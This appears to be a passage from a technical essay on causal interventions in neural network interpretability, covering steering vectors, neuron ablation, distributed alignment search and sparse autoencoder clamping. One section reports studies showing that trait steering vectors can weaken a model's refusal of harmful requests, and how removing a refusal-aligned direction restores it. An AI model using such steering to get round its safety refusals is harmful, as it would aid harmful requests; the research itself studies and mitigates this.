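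A researcher can check for this kind of ambiguity by holding the concept fixed and changing what it consists of. Adding (1, −1) leaves the sentiment at 2 but raises the rating score from 3 to 6, so the rating depends on more than the probe's total. In a real network, this check can reveal an ambiguity but can hardly rule one out, because a linear probe's score on a vector of 3,000 numbers stays the same along 2,999 independent directions. Some of those directions may encode other concepts, and moving along them would then have its own side effects.

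If the check finds an ambiguity, the researcher can report the result for a specific vector or, as Spirtes and Scheines suggest for cholesterol, give the range of possible effects. For the three vectors above, raising the sentiment by 2 raises the rating score by 0 to 6, depending on the vector.

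## Editing neurons and steering along a direction

An edit aimed at one feature usually disturbs others, and how much it does so depends largely on the angles between their directions. Suppose an activation is a sum of features, each with a strength f and a direction d of length one:

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The linear readout of feature j is the dot product h·dⱼ, which is what a later component receives if it reads along that direction. When a researcher steers by adding αd₁, the readout of feature j changes by:

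α(d₁·dⱼ)

Adding αd₁ to the activations changes each feature's readout by α times the dot product of that feature's direction with d₁. For feature 1 the dot product is 1, so its readout rises by α as intended. For a feature at right angles to d₁ the dot product is 0, so its readout doesn't change. Superposition makes some other features' directions overlap with d₁, so their readouts rise or fall too.

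In the earlier example of three features in a plane, where any two directions have a dot product of −½, adding 2 along d₁ changes the readouts by +2, −1 and −1. The readouts for features 2 and 3 fall because the added vector points partly away from their directions. These drops are side effects, since feature 1 didn't cause them.

Removing a direction has the same problem. To erase feature 1, researchers often project out its direction by subtracting (h·d₁)d₁ from h, which makes the feature's readout zero. Suppose only feature 2 is present, at strength 1. Feature 1's readout is then −½, only because the two directions overlap. Projecting out d₁ brings this readout to zero, but it also cuts feature 2's readout from 1 to 0.75, even though feature 1 was absent to begin with.

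### Zeroing a neuron

Setting a neuron to zero is the same as projecting out its axis. If neuron k has the value hₖ, zeroing it changes the readout of feature j by −hₖ times the k-th entry of dⱼ, so it affects every feature with a non-zero entry there. That may be many features, and each may also use many other neurons. This fits a finding from early connectionist research that Millière and Buckner recount. When researchers disabled nodes at random, performance tended to decline gradually, known as graceful degradation.

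If d₁ points along the first neuron's axis, the three directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The table gives the readouts when only feature 2 is present.

| Edit | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Add 2d₁ | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Project out d₁ (zero neuron 1) | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Zero neuron 2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Zeroing neuron 2 leaves feature 2 weakly active and makes feature 3 appear active to the same degree. If the output changed, the researcher couldn't tell whether the network had lost feature 2 or gained feature 3.

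### When thresholds hide the overlap

An edit can have no visible side effects on one prompt and serious ones on another, because later layers don't respond to every small change. Suppose each later component outputs zero when its readout is below zero. If only feature 1 is on, adding 2d₁ moves the readouts from 1, −½ and −½ to 3, −1½ and −1½, and the components for features 2 and 3 output zero both before and after the edit. If only feature 2 is on, the same edit switches it off, as the second row of the table shows.

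Steering can also have side effects at high strength that a test at low strength would miss. Two random directions in a space of 3,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of magnitude about 0.02, so most accidental overlaps are small. But suppose a feature has an overlap of 0.05 with d₁, and a component that reads it responds only above 0.3. If the readout starts at zero, steering at α = 4 raises it to 0.2 and has no effect, while steering at α = 8 raises it to 0.4 and switches the component on.

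One remedy is to remove from the steering vector whatever overlaps with the features to be protected. In the plane, removing the d₂ component from 2d₁ leaves 2d₁ + d₂, which changes the readouts of features 1, 2 and 3 by +1.5, 0 and −1.5. Feature 2 no longer changes, but the vector moves feature 3 more than before and feature 1 less than intended. With three features in two dimensions, no vector can move one of them alone. A real network has far more dimensions, but a researcher can only protect features whose directions are known.

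### What a mean-difference vector contains

So far, the researcher has known d₁. In practice, the steering vector is usually a mean difference, which contains every feature whose average strength differs between the two sets of prompts:

v = Δ₁d₁ + Δ₂d₂ + Δ₃d₃ + …

Here Δⱼ is the difference in feature j's average strength. If the "warm" examples are also somewhat sycophantic, v might be d(warmth) + 0.4d(sycophancy). Steering with v raises both traits even if their directions are at right angles.

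Something like this seems to have happened in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), which makes steering vectors orthogonal before combining them. This reduced interference but didn't eliminate it. For warmth and sycophancy, hardly any training examples were warm without being sycophantic, and changing the angle between the two vectors can't make up for that shortage. The paper attributes the shortage to examples that were meant to show only one trait but showed both.

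In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) looked for properties of the training activations that predict whether a vector will work. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two sets. Across six models and 38 multiple-choice datasets, it correlated at 0.76 with steerability, or how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rises with steering strength. To find out why, they generated artificial activations with a known true direction. The ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched that direction, and hardly at all with the largest overlap between features.

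The ratio helps predict success on the target, but it can't show that the vector is free of other traits. If every warm example is also flattering, the vector contains flattery even if the two sets are very well separated.

### Why steering fails on some inputs

A steering vector that works on average can fail on many individual prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested mean-difference vectors for 36 behaviours on Llama 2-7B-Chat, with 250 training pairs and 500 test prompts for each behaviour. Steering moved the model away from the target answer on about a third of the test prompts, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

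Braun found that steering was less reliable when the difference vectors from the training pairs pointed in different directions. The vector v is their average, so the more their directions vary, the more they cancel and the shorter v is. The individual differences were about twice as long as v for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. Steering also worked worse when the positive and negative activations overlapped along v. Braun concludes that a single fixed direction is a poor approximation to how the network represents these behaviours.

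Better prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun built vectors from seven types of training prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities (the dot product after scaling both to length one) between 0.07 and 0.86, yet no type clearly outperformed the rest. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one type tended to be easy to steer with the others. But the effects on individual prompts agreed much less, and for some pairs of training prompt types they were negatively correlated. So two vectors with the same label and the same average success can affect the same prompt differently.

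*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) adds random perpendicular directions to steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment. Across ten random directions per trait, these additions changed the trait by an average of 0.06 to 0.16 standard deviations in two models, which is usually considered negligible. So steering a trait successfully doesn't show which vector is the right one. The test covers only random directions, and a perpendicular direction that encodes another concept could leave the target trait unchanged but change much else.

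The effect of steering also depends on the layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied each network's output layer directly to its intermediate activations and measured how often this gave the right next word. Across 24 concepts and five models, the best accuracy at any layer predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small trained network could recover most answers from the activations, but the output layer could recover none. Steering had no effect in those layers and worked only in late ones. A failed steering experiment, like a failed patch, is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

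Billa's explanation also raises doubt about the cases where steering succeeds. On this account, steering works when the output layer turns the vector into a higher score for the target word. A vector that raises the score for "Paris" this directly may bypass whatever variable the network normally uses to choose a city, which would violate M2.

When steering fails, researchers can often make it work by increasing its strength, but this can make the text worse. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at standard strengths failed on about a quarter of prompts. A multiplier of 8 almost always shifted the scores, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic, a sign that the edit may have pushed activations outside their normal range.

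Because effects vary between prompts, a causal claim based on an average effect describes a mixture of different effects. The average can be positive even when the effect is reversed on many prompts, and it can be near zero when large effects cancel. Researchers should report the spread as well as the mean.

### Steering 67 behaviours

The most systematic measurement of what else steering changes comes from Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They studied 67 behaviours, ranging from coding habits to empathy and refusal, in three open-weight models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model they built a cross-effect matrix, whose rows are the behaviours they steered and whose columns are the behaviours they measured:

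1. For each behaviour, they computed a mean difference from about 50 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt expressed the behaviour and the other suppressed it.
2. They added the resulting direction at one middle layer and at every token position, on 96 prompts. They used five strengths, all below the point where the text degenerated, and generated four answers at each.
3. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly all of them on a scale from 1 to 4.
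4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the score for behaviour j as the strength of steering i increased. The average slope over the prompts is the matrix entry Mᵢⱼ. Multiplying it by the width of the range of strengths gives the total change in score.

They kept a row only if steering reliably changed the steered behaviour's own score, which left 52, 52 and 47 rows. After correcting for the number of tests, they found significant effects in 33–50% of the pairs, or roughly 22–33 other behaviours for each one steered. The median significant effect was 0.20–0.25 points on the four-point scale, but some were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points, and steering towards minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92. Changes smaller than about 0.1 points were hard to detect, so some of the remaining pairs may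 have weak effects too.

One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in each matrix. Vectors that increased initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching also reduced terse answers, and vice versa. The scoring model seems unlikely to be the source of this pattern, because on unsteered answers the leading pattern explained only 9–10% of the variation in scores. Response length explained at most 19% of the effects.

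As a control, Ong and colleagues steered along random directions, which changed scores by only about 0.007 points even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This suggests that the effects depend on the learned directions. But the control used one random seed and covered just six cells, far fewer than are in the matrix it supports.

The scores deserve some caution. A second model agreed closely with the first, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but human agreement was less consistent. One author rated 15 behaviours without seeing the model's scores, and the two rankings agreed well enough to meet the preset standard on only four.

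### Effects that run in opposite directions

Ong and colleagues found that among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18–26% had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Overlap alone can't explain these opposite signs if later layers read features along the same directions that researchers steer, because d₁·d₂ equals d₂·d₁ and both effects would have the same sign. The similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in effects, even with the best of several measures for each model.

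It is tempting to conclude that one behaviour must be causing the other. But contaminated vectors can produce opposite signs without any causation between the behaviours. Suppose thoroughness (T) and disclosing uncertainty (U) have perpendicular directions, and the training prompts yield these vectors:

v(T) = d(T) + 0.5d(U)

v(U) = d(U) − 0.5d(T)

This would happen if the thorough examples also disclosed more uncertainty, while the examples that disclosed uncertainty were shorter and less thorough. Steering with v(T) raises U by 0.5, and steering with v(U) lowers T by 0.5. The two vectors have a dot product of zero, so a similarity check would not reveal these side effects.

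Ong and colleagues also tried to forecast the effects without steering. They used ordinary text to learn a linear map W from the steered layer to one four or five layers later, and a probe rⱼ for each behaviour. Their forecast of Mᵢⱼ is the dot product of Wvᵢ with rⱼ, which can differ from their forecast of Mⱼᵢ. For the largest tenth of predicted effects, the forecast got the sign right 68–78% of the time, against 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. Cosine similarity did nearly as well on its own largest predictions, at 66–75%. A successful forecast can help researchers decide what to check before steering, but it doesn't show whether vᵢ changed behaviour j directly or by changing behaviour i.

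### Side effect or downstream effect?

Ong and colleagues call all of these changes side effects. Some may be downstream effects instead. Their opening example is that making a model more concise can make it seem less expert. This could happen in at least two ways:

- vector → concision → fewer explanations → seems less expert
- vector → informality → seems less expert

The first is a downstream effect of concision, and the second is a side effect that might arise if the concise training examples resembled text messages. Both would appear as the same negative number in the matrix.

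In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prompted models to adopt a style and had another model compare the answers with neutral ones. Because length can sway the comparison, the current version of the paper leaves out "concise" and keeps all answers to a similar length. Among the 13 remaining styles, asking for friendliness made six of eight models seem less professional in everyday conversation. Friendly answers contained more words such as "wonderful" and "lovely", which are both friendly and unprofessional. The drop in professionalism therefore looks more like a consequence of how the models express friendliness than a separate change, although Cho and colleagues make no claim about causal relations between the styles. When they steered the models to restore the lost trait, the requested style weakened by about 22 percentage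 points on average.

To find out which explanation is right for concision, a researcher could steer with several vectors built from different kinds of training prompt. Suppose one vector makes answers a point more concise and a point more informal, and perceived expertise falls by 0.6. Another makes them a point more concise without changing their formality, and expertise falls by 0.2. If the effects add up, concision accounts for 0.2 of the first fall and informality for 0.4. Because the second vector doesn't change formality, concision doesn't by itself make the answers informal, so the informality under the first vector is a side effect. If expertise fell equally with every vector, a downstream effect would become more likely but not certain, because concise examples might be informal in every training set.

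The researcher can also block the suspected route by steering as before while holding concision at its unsteered level, for example by resetting the activations that encode it at a later layer. If expertise still falls, the vector must be affecting it some other way. Adjusting for response length, as Ong and colleagues did, is a rough version of this test, since length is only part of concision. The full version needs a clean edit to concision, which the researcher lacked to begin with.

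A researcher can also try to remove the unwanted effect from the vector while keeping the intended one. For example, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that steering towards traits such as self-awareness can make models comply with more harmful requests. In five of six models, a vector's similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in this effect. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that similarity and changes in refusal. However, the two studies measured different outcomes. Li and colleagues tested harmful requests designed to get round the model's safeguards, while Ong and colleagues scored how strictly models treated a broad mix of prompts, only some of them borderline.

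Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, then searched for a single direction r to remove from each steering vector:

v* = v − (r·v)r

They chose r to make the model refuse harmful requests again while keeping its behaviour on the target trait close to what the original vector produced. In three models, this largely or fully restored refusals with little loss of the trait. If the trait itself had been weakening refusals, they should have stayed weak, so the result suggests that the weakening was a side effect of the original vector. But two of the models complied with fewer harmful requests than they did without steering. The new vector may therefore have strengthened refusals itself, which would have masked any weakening the trait caused. A better test would restore refusals to exactly their unsteered level, then check whether they still change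 as the trait gets stronger.

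## Patching a subspace found by optimisation

Researchers usually compute a steering vector first and find out what it does afterwards. With distributed alignment search (DAS), they instead adjust the edit itself until it has the effect that a hypothesis predicts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the method and tried it on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects match in kind:

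(w = x) = (y = z)

The answer is true if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. A natural hypothesis is that the network first works out whether w = x and whether y = z, then compares the results. DAS tests it as follows:

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many dimensions to assign to each concept.
2. Run the network on a base input and on a source input, and multiply both activations by a rotation matrix R. This describes the same vectors in new coordinates.
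3. Replace the base's coordinates for one concept with the source's. Leave the other coordinates alone, rotate back and let the network finish.
4. Compare the output with the hypothesis's prediction for the same swap. Adjust R by gradient descent to improve the match, keeping the network's weights fixed.

Suppose the base is (A, A, B, C), where only the first pair is equal, so the answer is false. In the source (D, E, F, F), the first pair is unequal. If the swap transfers only the value of "w = x", both pairs count as unequal and the network should answer true. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the output matches the prediction.

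In a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached 100% at the first layer. A brute-force search over groups of whole neurons reached 60%, and the neurons closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. Guessing would score about 50%. These figures come from the examples used to learn the rotation.

### Why a rotation could make the edit cleaner

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that patching neurons works only if a concept has neurons to itself. In the earlier example of two tilted neurons, each concept is spread across both. Their values are 0.94A + 0.34B and −0.34A + 0.94B, and the output is 1 if they add up to more than 1.8. With A on and B off, the values are 0.94 and −0.34. With both on, they are 1.28 and 0.60. Copying neuron 2 from the second case into the first is meant to switch B on, but the sum is only 1.54, so the output stays at 0. In rotated coordinates the researcher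 can swap B itself, which changes the values to 1.28 and 0.60 and the output to 1.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis. Patching individual neurons is the special case in which the transformation is the identity.

DAS also changes the activation only within the chosen subspace, whereas a whole-vector patch overwrites every direction. If the other concepts lie in directions perpendicular to the subspace, the edit satisfies M4. The researcher doesn't have to pick a strength, because the network computed the new coordinates on the source input.

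But a perfect score doesn't settle which concept the subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues also tested BERT on sentence pairs such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". They found a subspace that seemed to represent whether the first word entails the second, with 100% accuracy. A second rotation split this subspace into two parts that encoded the identities of the words, with 97–98% accuracy. The swap had replaced the pair of words, which changed the entailment relation too. The equality relation in the first experiment did not split this way.

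### A patch that works through an unused coordinate

DAS rewards edits for producing the right output, whatever route they take. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this can go wrong. Suppose an activation has two coordinates:

- a is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but later layers ignore it.
- b is 0 on every ordinary input, but later layers would respond if it changed.

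The source is (1, 0) and the base is (−1, 0). Patching along a direction v of length one gives:

patched = base + (v·source − v·base)v

With v = (1, 1)/√2, the two dot products are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the bracket equals √2. The patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to the base, which becomes (0, 1).

| Edit | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Patch a | (1, 0) | unchanged |
| Patch b | (−1, 0) | unchanged |
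| Patch the whole vector | (1, 0) | unchanged |
| Patch along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | changes |

The inputs differ only in a, but the patch converts part of that difference into a change in b. The output then changes as if the network had used the concept, although the network never used b for this task. If X is the concept, the edit is fat-handed, because b affects the output by a route that doesn't pass through X. Makelov and colleagues call a "disconnected" and b "dormant", and they call the effect an interpretability illusion.

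They expect it to be common inside MLP layers. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions have no effect on anything later. Some of these are likely to vary with a concept that the residual stream carries past the layer. Other hidden directions can write whatever later components read. DAS can combine these two kinds of direction even if the layer plays no part in the task.

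### The experiments on GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after a clause like "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 Small usually completes this with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP at layer 8 made no significant contribution.

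Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name position in that MLP's hidden layer and another in the residual stream just after it. They then patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. They measured how much of the logit gap between the two names the patch removed (more than 100% means the preference reversed on average) and how often the patched network predicted the wrong name.

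As a check, they removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched along the rest. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so for residual stream directions they removed the part that the three main name-copying heads don't read.

| Patch | Gap removed | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
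| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction, unread part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The residual stream direction passes the check, but the MLP direction fails it. Patching the MLP direction also had a far larger effect than patching the whole hidden layer that contains it, as in the two-coordinate example. Makelov and colleagues tested on names, objects, places and sentence templates absent from the DAS training data, so testing on held-out examples alone would not have exposed the problem.

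Using 100 dimensions instead of one didn't help. With 100, the MLP patch removed 62% of the gap, but only 17% once they separated the disconnected parts from the rest. They also computed the patch's effect through an MLP with random weights and added it to the real layer's output. DAS found a direction there with an even stronger effect, which suggests that the layer's position in the network matters more than its learned weights.

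In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, patching DAS directions in MLP layers often replaced one fact with another, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Removing the disconnected part or patching the whole hidden layer again eliminated the effect. These patches closely resemble the edits made by ROME, a method that changes a fact by adding a simple correction to one layer's weights. This may explain the earlier finding that ROME can work even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a network stores a fact.

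### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such patches exist but reject the word "illusion". They regard them as discoveries about distributed representations. The activations that inputs produce can have components along directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation will often have a disconnected part too.

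They make the point with Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which copies a number x to its output:

hidden values = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The signal travels through h₃. Patching h₃ from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. Makelov and colleagues regard only the second patch as illusory. But when Wu and colleagues remove the disconnected part of the h₃ direction, the output falls from 5 to 1.8, so the patch loses 80% of its effect. A direction that everyone considers genuine therefore fails this check.

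This loss arises because they don't rescale the shortened vector. It gives the full 5 when rescaled to length one, but so does the remainder of the supposedly illusory direction. The check therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling.

Wu and colleagues add that the toy network has more than one correct description. If we rotate its first two coordinates by 45 degrees, the output becomes x − x + x. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the first x term, which the second normally cancels, so in this description the patch acts on a real variable. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the rotated description works equally well in the toy network.

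In their reply, Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. They think an interchange accuracy of about 4%, in a model that gets 91.6% of the original sentences right, suggests that the search found nothing. Their own run of DAS gave 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They consider the logit gap misleading, because a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the gap without changing the answer. In the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and didn't test it on others, so it may do no more than return the source's answer.

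The criticism of the experiments on facts seems right, and it makes them weaker evidence than the experiments on names. The criticism of the logit gap is less persuasive. Makelov and colleagues point out that four heads write the position signal and three main heads read it, so one component could contribute substantially without flipping the answer on its own. The gap in this task also averages about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1, so removing half of it is a much larger change than the one in Wu and colleagues' example.

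### What remains in dispute

Both sides agree on the arithmetic and find that DAS works well in the residual stream. They disagree about whether an MLP like the one at layer 8 contains two representations that cancel each other out or no relevant ones.

Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation unlikely because it would have to be almost exact and occur in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components. Their random-weights result also suggests that such directions exist whatever the layer has learned. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported example as evidence of latent causal structure. They add that causal abstraction theory doesn't identify one set of coordinates as the true one, although testing more of the hidden variables can rule out some descriptions.

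An auditor often doesn't need to decide between the two readings. Whether b stays at zero or two copies cancel, the MLP's net contribution to the answer on ordinary prompts is negligible unless someone patches it. The patch is evidence that changing this direction can change the output, but not that the network normally relies on the direction to choose a name.

Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the residual stream, since every update at a token's position passes through it, and checking the result with evidence other than the model's final output. They did this by confirming that the heads known to signal name position write to the direction DAS had found in the residual stream.

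### Whether the subspace holds only one attribute

A subspace that the network does use may still encode more than the target concept. RAVEL, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues described earlier, measures this with its isolation score. The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Some attributes of a city follow from others, as continent follows from country, and some are only loosely related, such as latitude and longitude.

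Rotating the coordinates improved the scores. A method that learns which whole neurons to swap scored 52.2% on held-out entities and 49.8% on held-out prompt templates, 4.3 and 7.5 points below DAS. Sparse autoencoders, which are trained without attribute labels, scored 48.6% and 46.8%.

Standard DAS still produced large side effects. Patching the subspace it found for a city's continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. The variant that penalises such changes, multi-task DAS, minimises a combined loss:

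loss = error on the target attribute + average error on the other attributes

With the penalty, most unwanted changes to other city attributes became small. Language and continent became separable, but latitude and longitude remained hard to separate, as did country and language. The penalty works only for attributes that the researcher thought to include.

Larger subspaces generally changed the target more reliably but disturbed the other attributes more. The isolation score for a city's country also depended on the layer, rising from about 0.5 at layer 8 of Llama2-7B to 0.8 at layer 16. An edit at layer 8 might therefore fail to isolate the country even though the network separates it from other attributes in later layers.

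In the newer benchmark *MIB*, DAS was again the best method for locating causal variables, while SAE latents did no better than ordinary neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition built on MIB, methods that used non-linear functions in training substantially improved the scores for locating causal variables.

### When the alignment is too flexible

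Those gains are hard to interpret, because a sufficiently flexible alignment can fit almost any hypothesis. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replace the rotation in DAS with an arbitrary reversible function. They prove that some such function then aligns any network perfectly with any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
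- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, suitably ordered, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps that use values computed on actual inputs, including values computed after earlier swaps. Roughly, it holds because each activation identifies its input. A flexible enough function can recover both inputs from the swapped coordinates, compute the output that the hypothesis predicts and return an activation that produces it. The alignment then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

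The proof shows that such a function exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear alignments and tested them on held-out examples. On the task of comparing two pairs, accuracy with a rotation fell sharply by the third layer, while accuracy with a non-linear alignment was nearly perfect at every layer. Non-linear alignment also exceeded 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

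They repeated the test on the task of choosing between two names, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The hypothesis was that the model first detects the order of the names. Non-linear alignments matched this hypothesis perfectly in randomly initialised models of every size. These models don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover this result. In the largest model, the alignment's accuracy stayed nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

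Sutter and colleagues could not fit every hypothesis in practice. When they tested whether the pair-comparing network stores the first object, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of alignment. They suspect that their non-linear function was too small.

Requiring a rotation avoids the theorem, but it assumes that networks store concepts in linear subspaces, and there is evidence that they store some concepts in other ways. The requirement also doesn't rule out spurious fits. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could raise accuracy above chance even on random networks if the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) takes a valid alignment as given and examines which changes of representation preserve it, so it doesn't show whether a newly learned alignment is valid.

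The simplicity of the alignment needed may still be informative. In the largest Pythia model, simpler non-linear alignments reached perfect accuracy only as training progressed, and a rotation came close only in the fully trained model. The rotation's success is therefore evidence about what the model learned, whereas the most flexible alignment would have succeeded even before training.

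## Clamping a sparse autoencoder latent

Unlike distributed alignment search, a sparse autoencoder supplies thousands of directions without requiring researchers to start with a hypothesis. They use example texts to infer what each latent responds to, then test that inference by clamping the latent.

Write ĥ for the sum of directions that the SAE's decoder produces, zⱼ for the strength that its encoder gives to latent j, and ε for the reconstruction error:

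h = ĥ + ε

Clamping latent j at a value c changes the sum by (c − zⱼ)dⱼ. If the researcher keeps ε, the activation becomes:

h + (c − zⱼ)dⱼ

Clamping a latent steers along dⱼ with a strength that depends on the prompt. Clamping it at 5 adds 5dⱼ where the latent was at 0, but subtracts 3dⱼ where it was at 8. To avoid such reversals, *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) adds a fixed multiple of dⱼ instead.

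If the researcher puts the edited reconstruction in place of h, ε disappears:

h − ε + (c − zⱼ)dⱼ

The edit now sets the latent and removes the reconstruction error ε, and either change could alter the output. Even clamping the latent at its existing value changes the activation by −ε. This violates M2 because removing ε can affect the output without going through the latent.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues edited SAE latents this way in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024). They note that the result reflects the SAE's error as well as the intervention. They added steering vectors directly to the original activation, which avoids this error. They found that edits often made the text less coherent. For the SAEs, some of this may have come from losing ε.

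A third option is to drop ε from both runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) does this when measuring the effects of single latents.

| Method | Unedited run | Edited run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep ε | h | h + (c − zⱼ)dⱼ | (c − zⱼ)dⱼ |
| Drop ε from the edited run | h | ĥ + (c − zⱼ)dⱼ | (c − zⱼ)dⱼ − ε |
| Drop ε from both runs | ĥ | ĥ + (c − zⱼ)dⱼ | (c − zⱼ)dⱼ |

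The last method isolates the latent, but does so in a network already running on a reconstruction. The latent might matter more there than it normally does, for example if ε usually carries some of the same information.

### What the reconstruction error contains

In the SAEs that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained on the small model Pythia-70M for *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the reconstruction error accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Losing an error this small might do little harm if it were random noise.

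Gurnee tested this in 2024 by comparing reconstructions with random vectors at the same distance from the original activation. According to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the reconstructions raised the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the next token, by about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did.

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* also found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. The predictable half seems to hold more of the features that the SAE hasn't learned. The rest may include "introduced error", which the SAE creates. If so, dropping ε would delete some real features and leave the SAE's own mistakes uncorrected.

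There is little newer evidence on this. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an informal research log, describes middle-layer SAEs that appear to explain more of the variance as scale increases, while the network behaves less normally when run on their reconstructions. This is a reason to report both the variance explained and how much dropping ε changes the network's loss.

Marks and colleagues included the error in the causal graph. Each latent and each error vector was a node, and they estimated an indirect effect for every node. They applied this to subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "is" after "The teacher" and "are" after "The teachers". Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the network's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the network, while removing the errors in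 the attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

An error node shows how much of the behaviour the latents leave unexplained, but not which concept is responsible, since the error is a whole vector and may represent many concepts.

Keeping ε also has a drawback, because ε may still contain some of the concept that a researcher is trying to remove. One cause is an L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the SAE's active latents and so biases those strengths downwards. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this bias in a small synthetic network by keeping the same active latents and re-optimising their strengths, which rose by 22.5% on average. If a latent has a strength of 1 when the best value is 1.225, zeroing it leaves 0.225 times its direction in ε. A TopK SAE, which keeps only the k strongest latents and has no L1 penalty, showed no systematic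 shortfall.

How much this matters depends on the task. Marks and colleagues eliminated the network's performance on subject–verb agreement by ablating a few nodes, even though they left every error vector in place.

### Absorption

A latent can also write more than one feature. Let f₀ and f₁ be perpendicular directions of length one for "starts with S" and "is the word *short*", and suppose the activation on "short" is f₀ + f₁. An SAE could reconstruct this activation with two active latents, one for each feature. But training rewards sparsity, and the SAE can reconstruct it equally well with only the second latent active if that latent's direction is f₀ + f₁. If the SAE's directions are scaled to length one, this lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to √2.

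Latent A writes f₀, and latent B writes f₀ + f₁. On "short", A is 0 and B is 1. The table shows how much of each feature remains after each edit.

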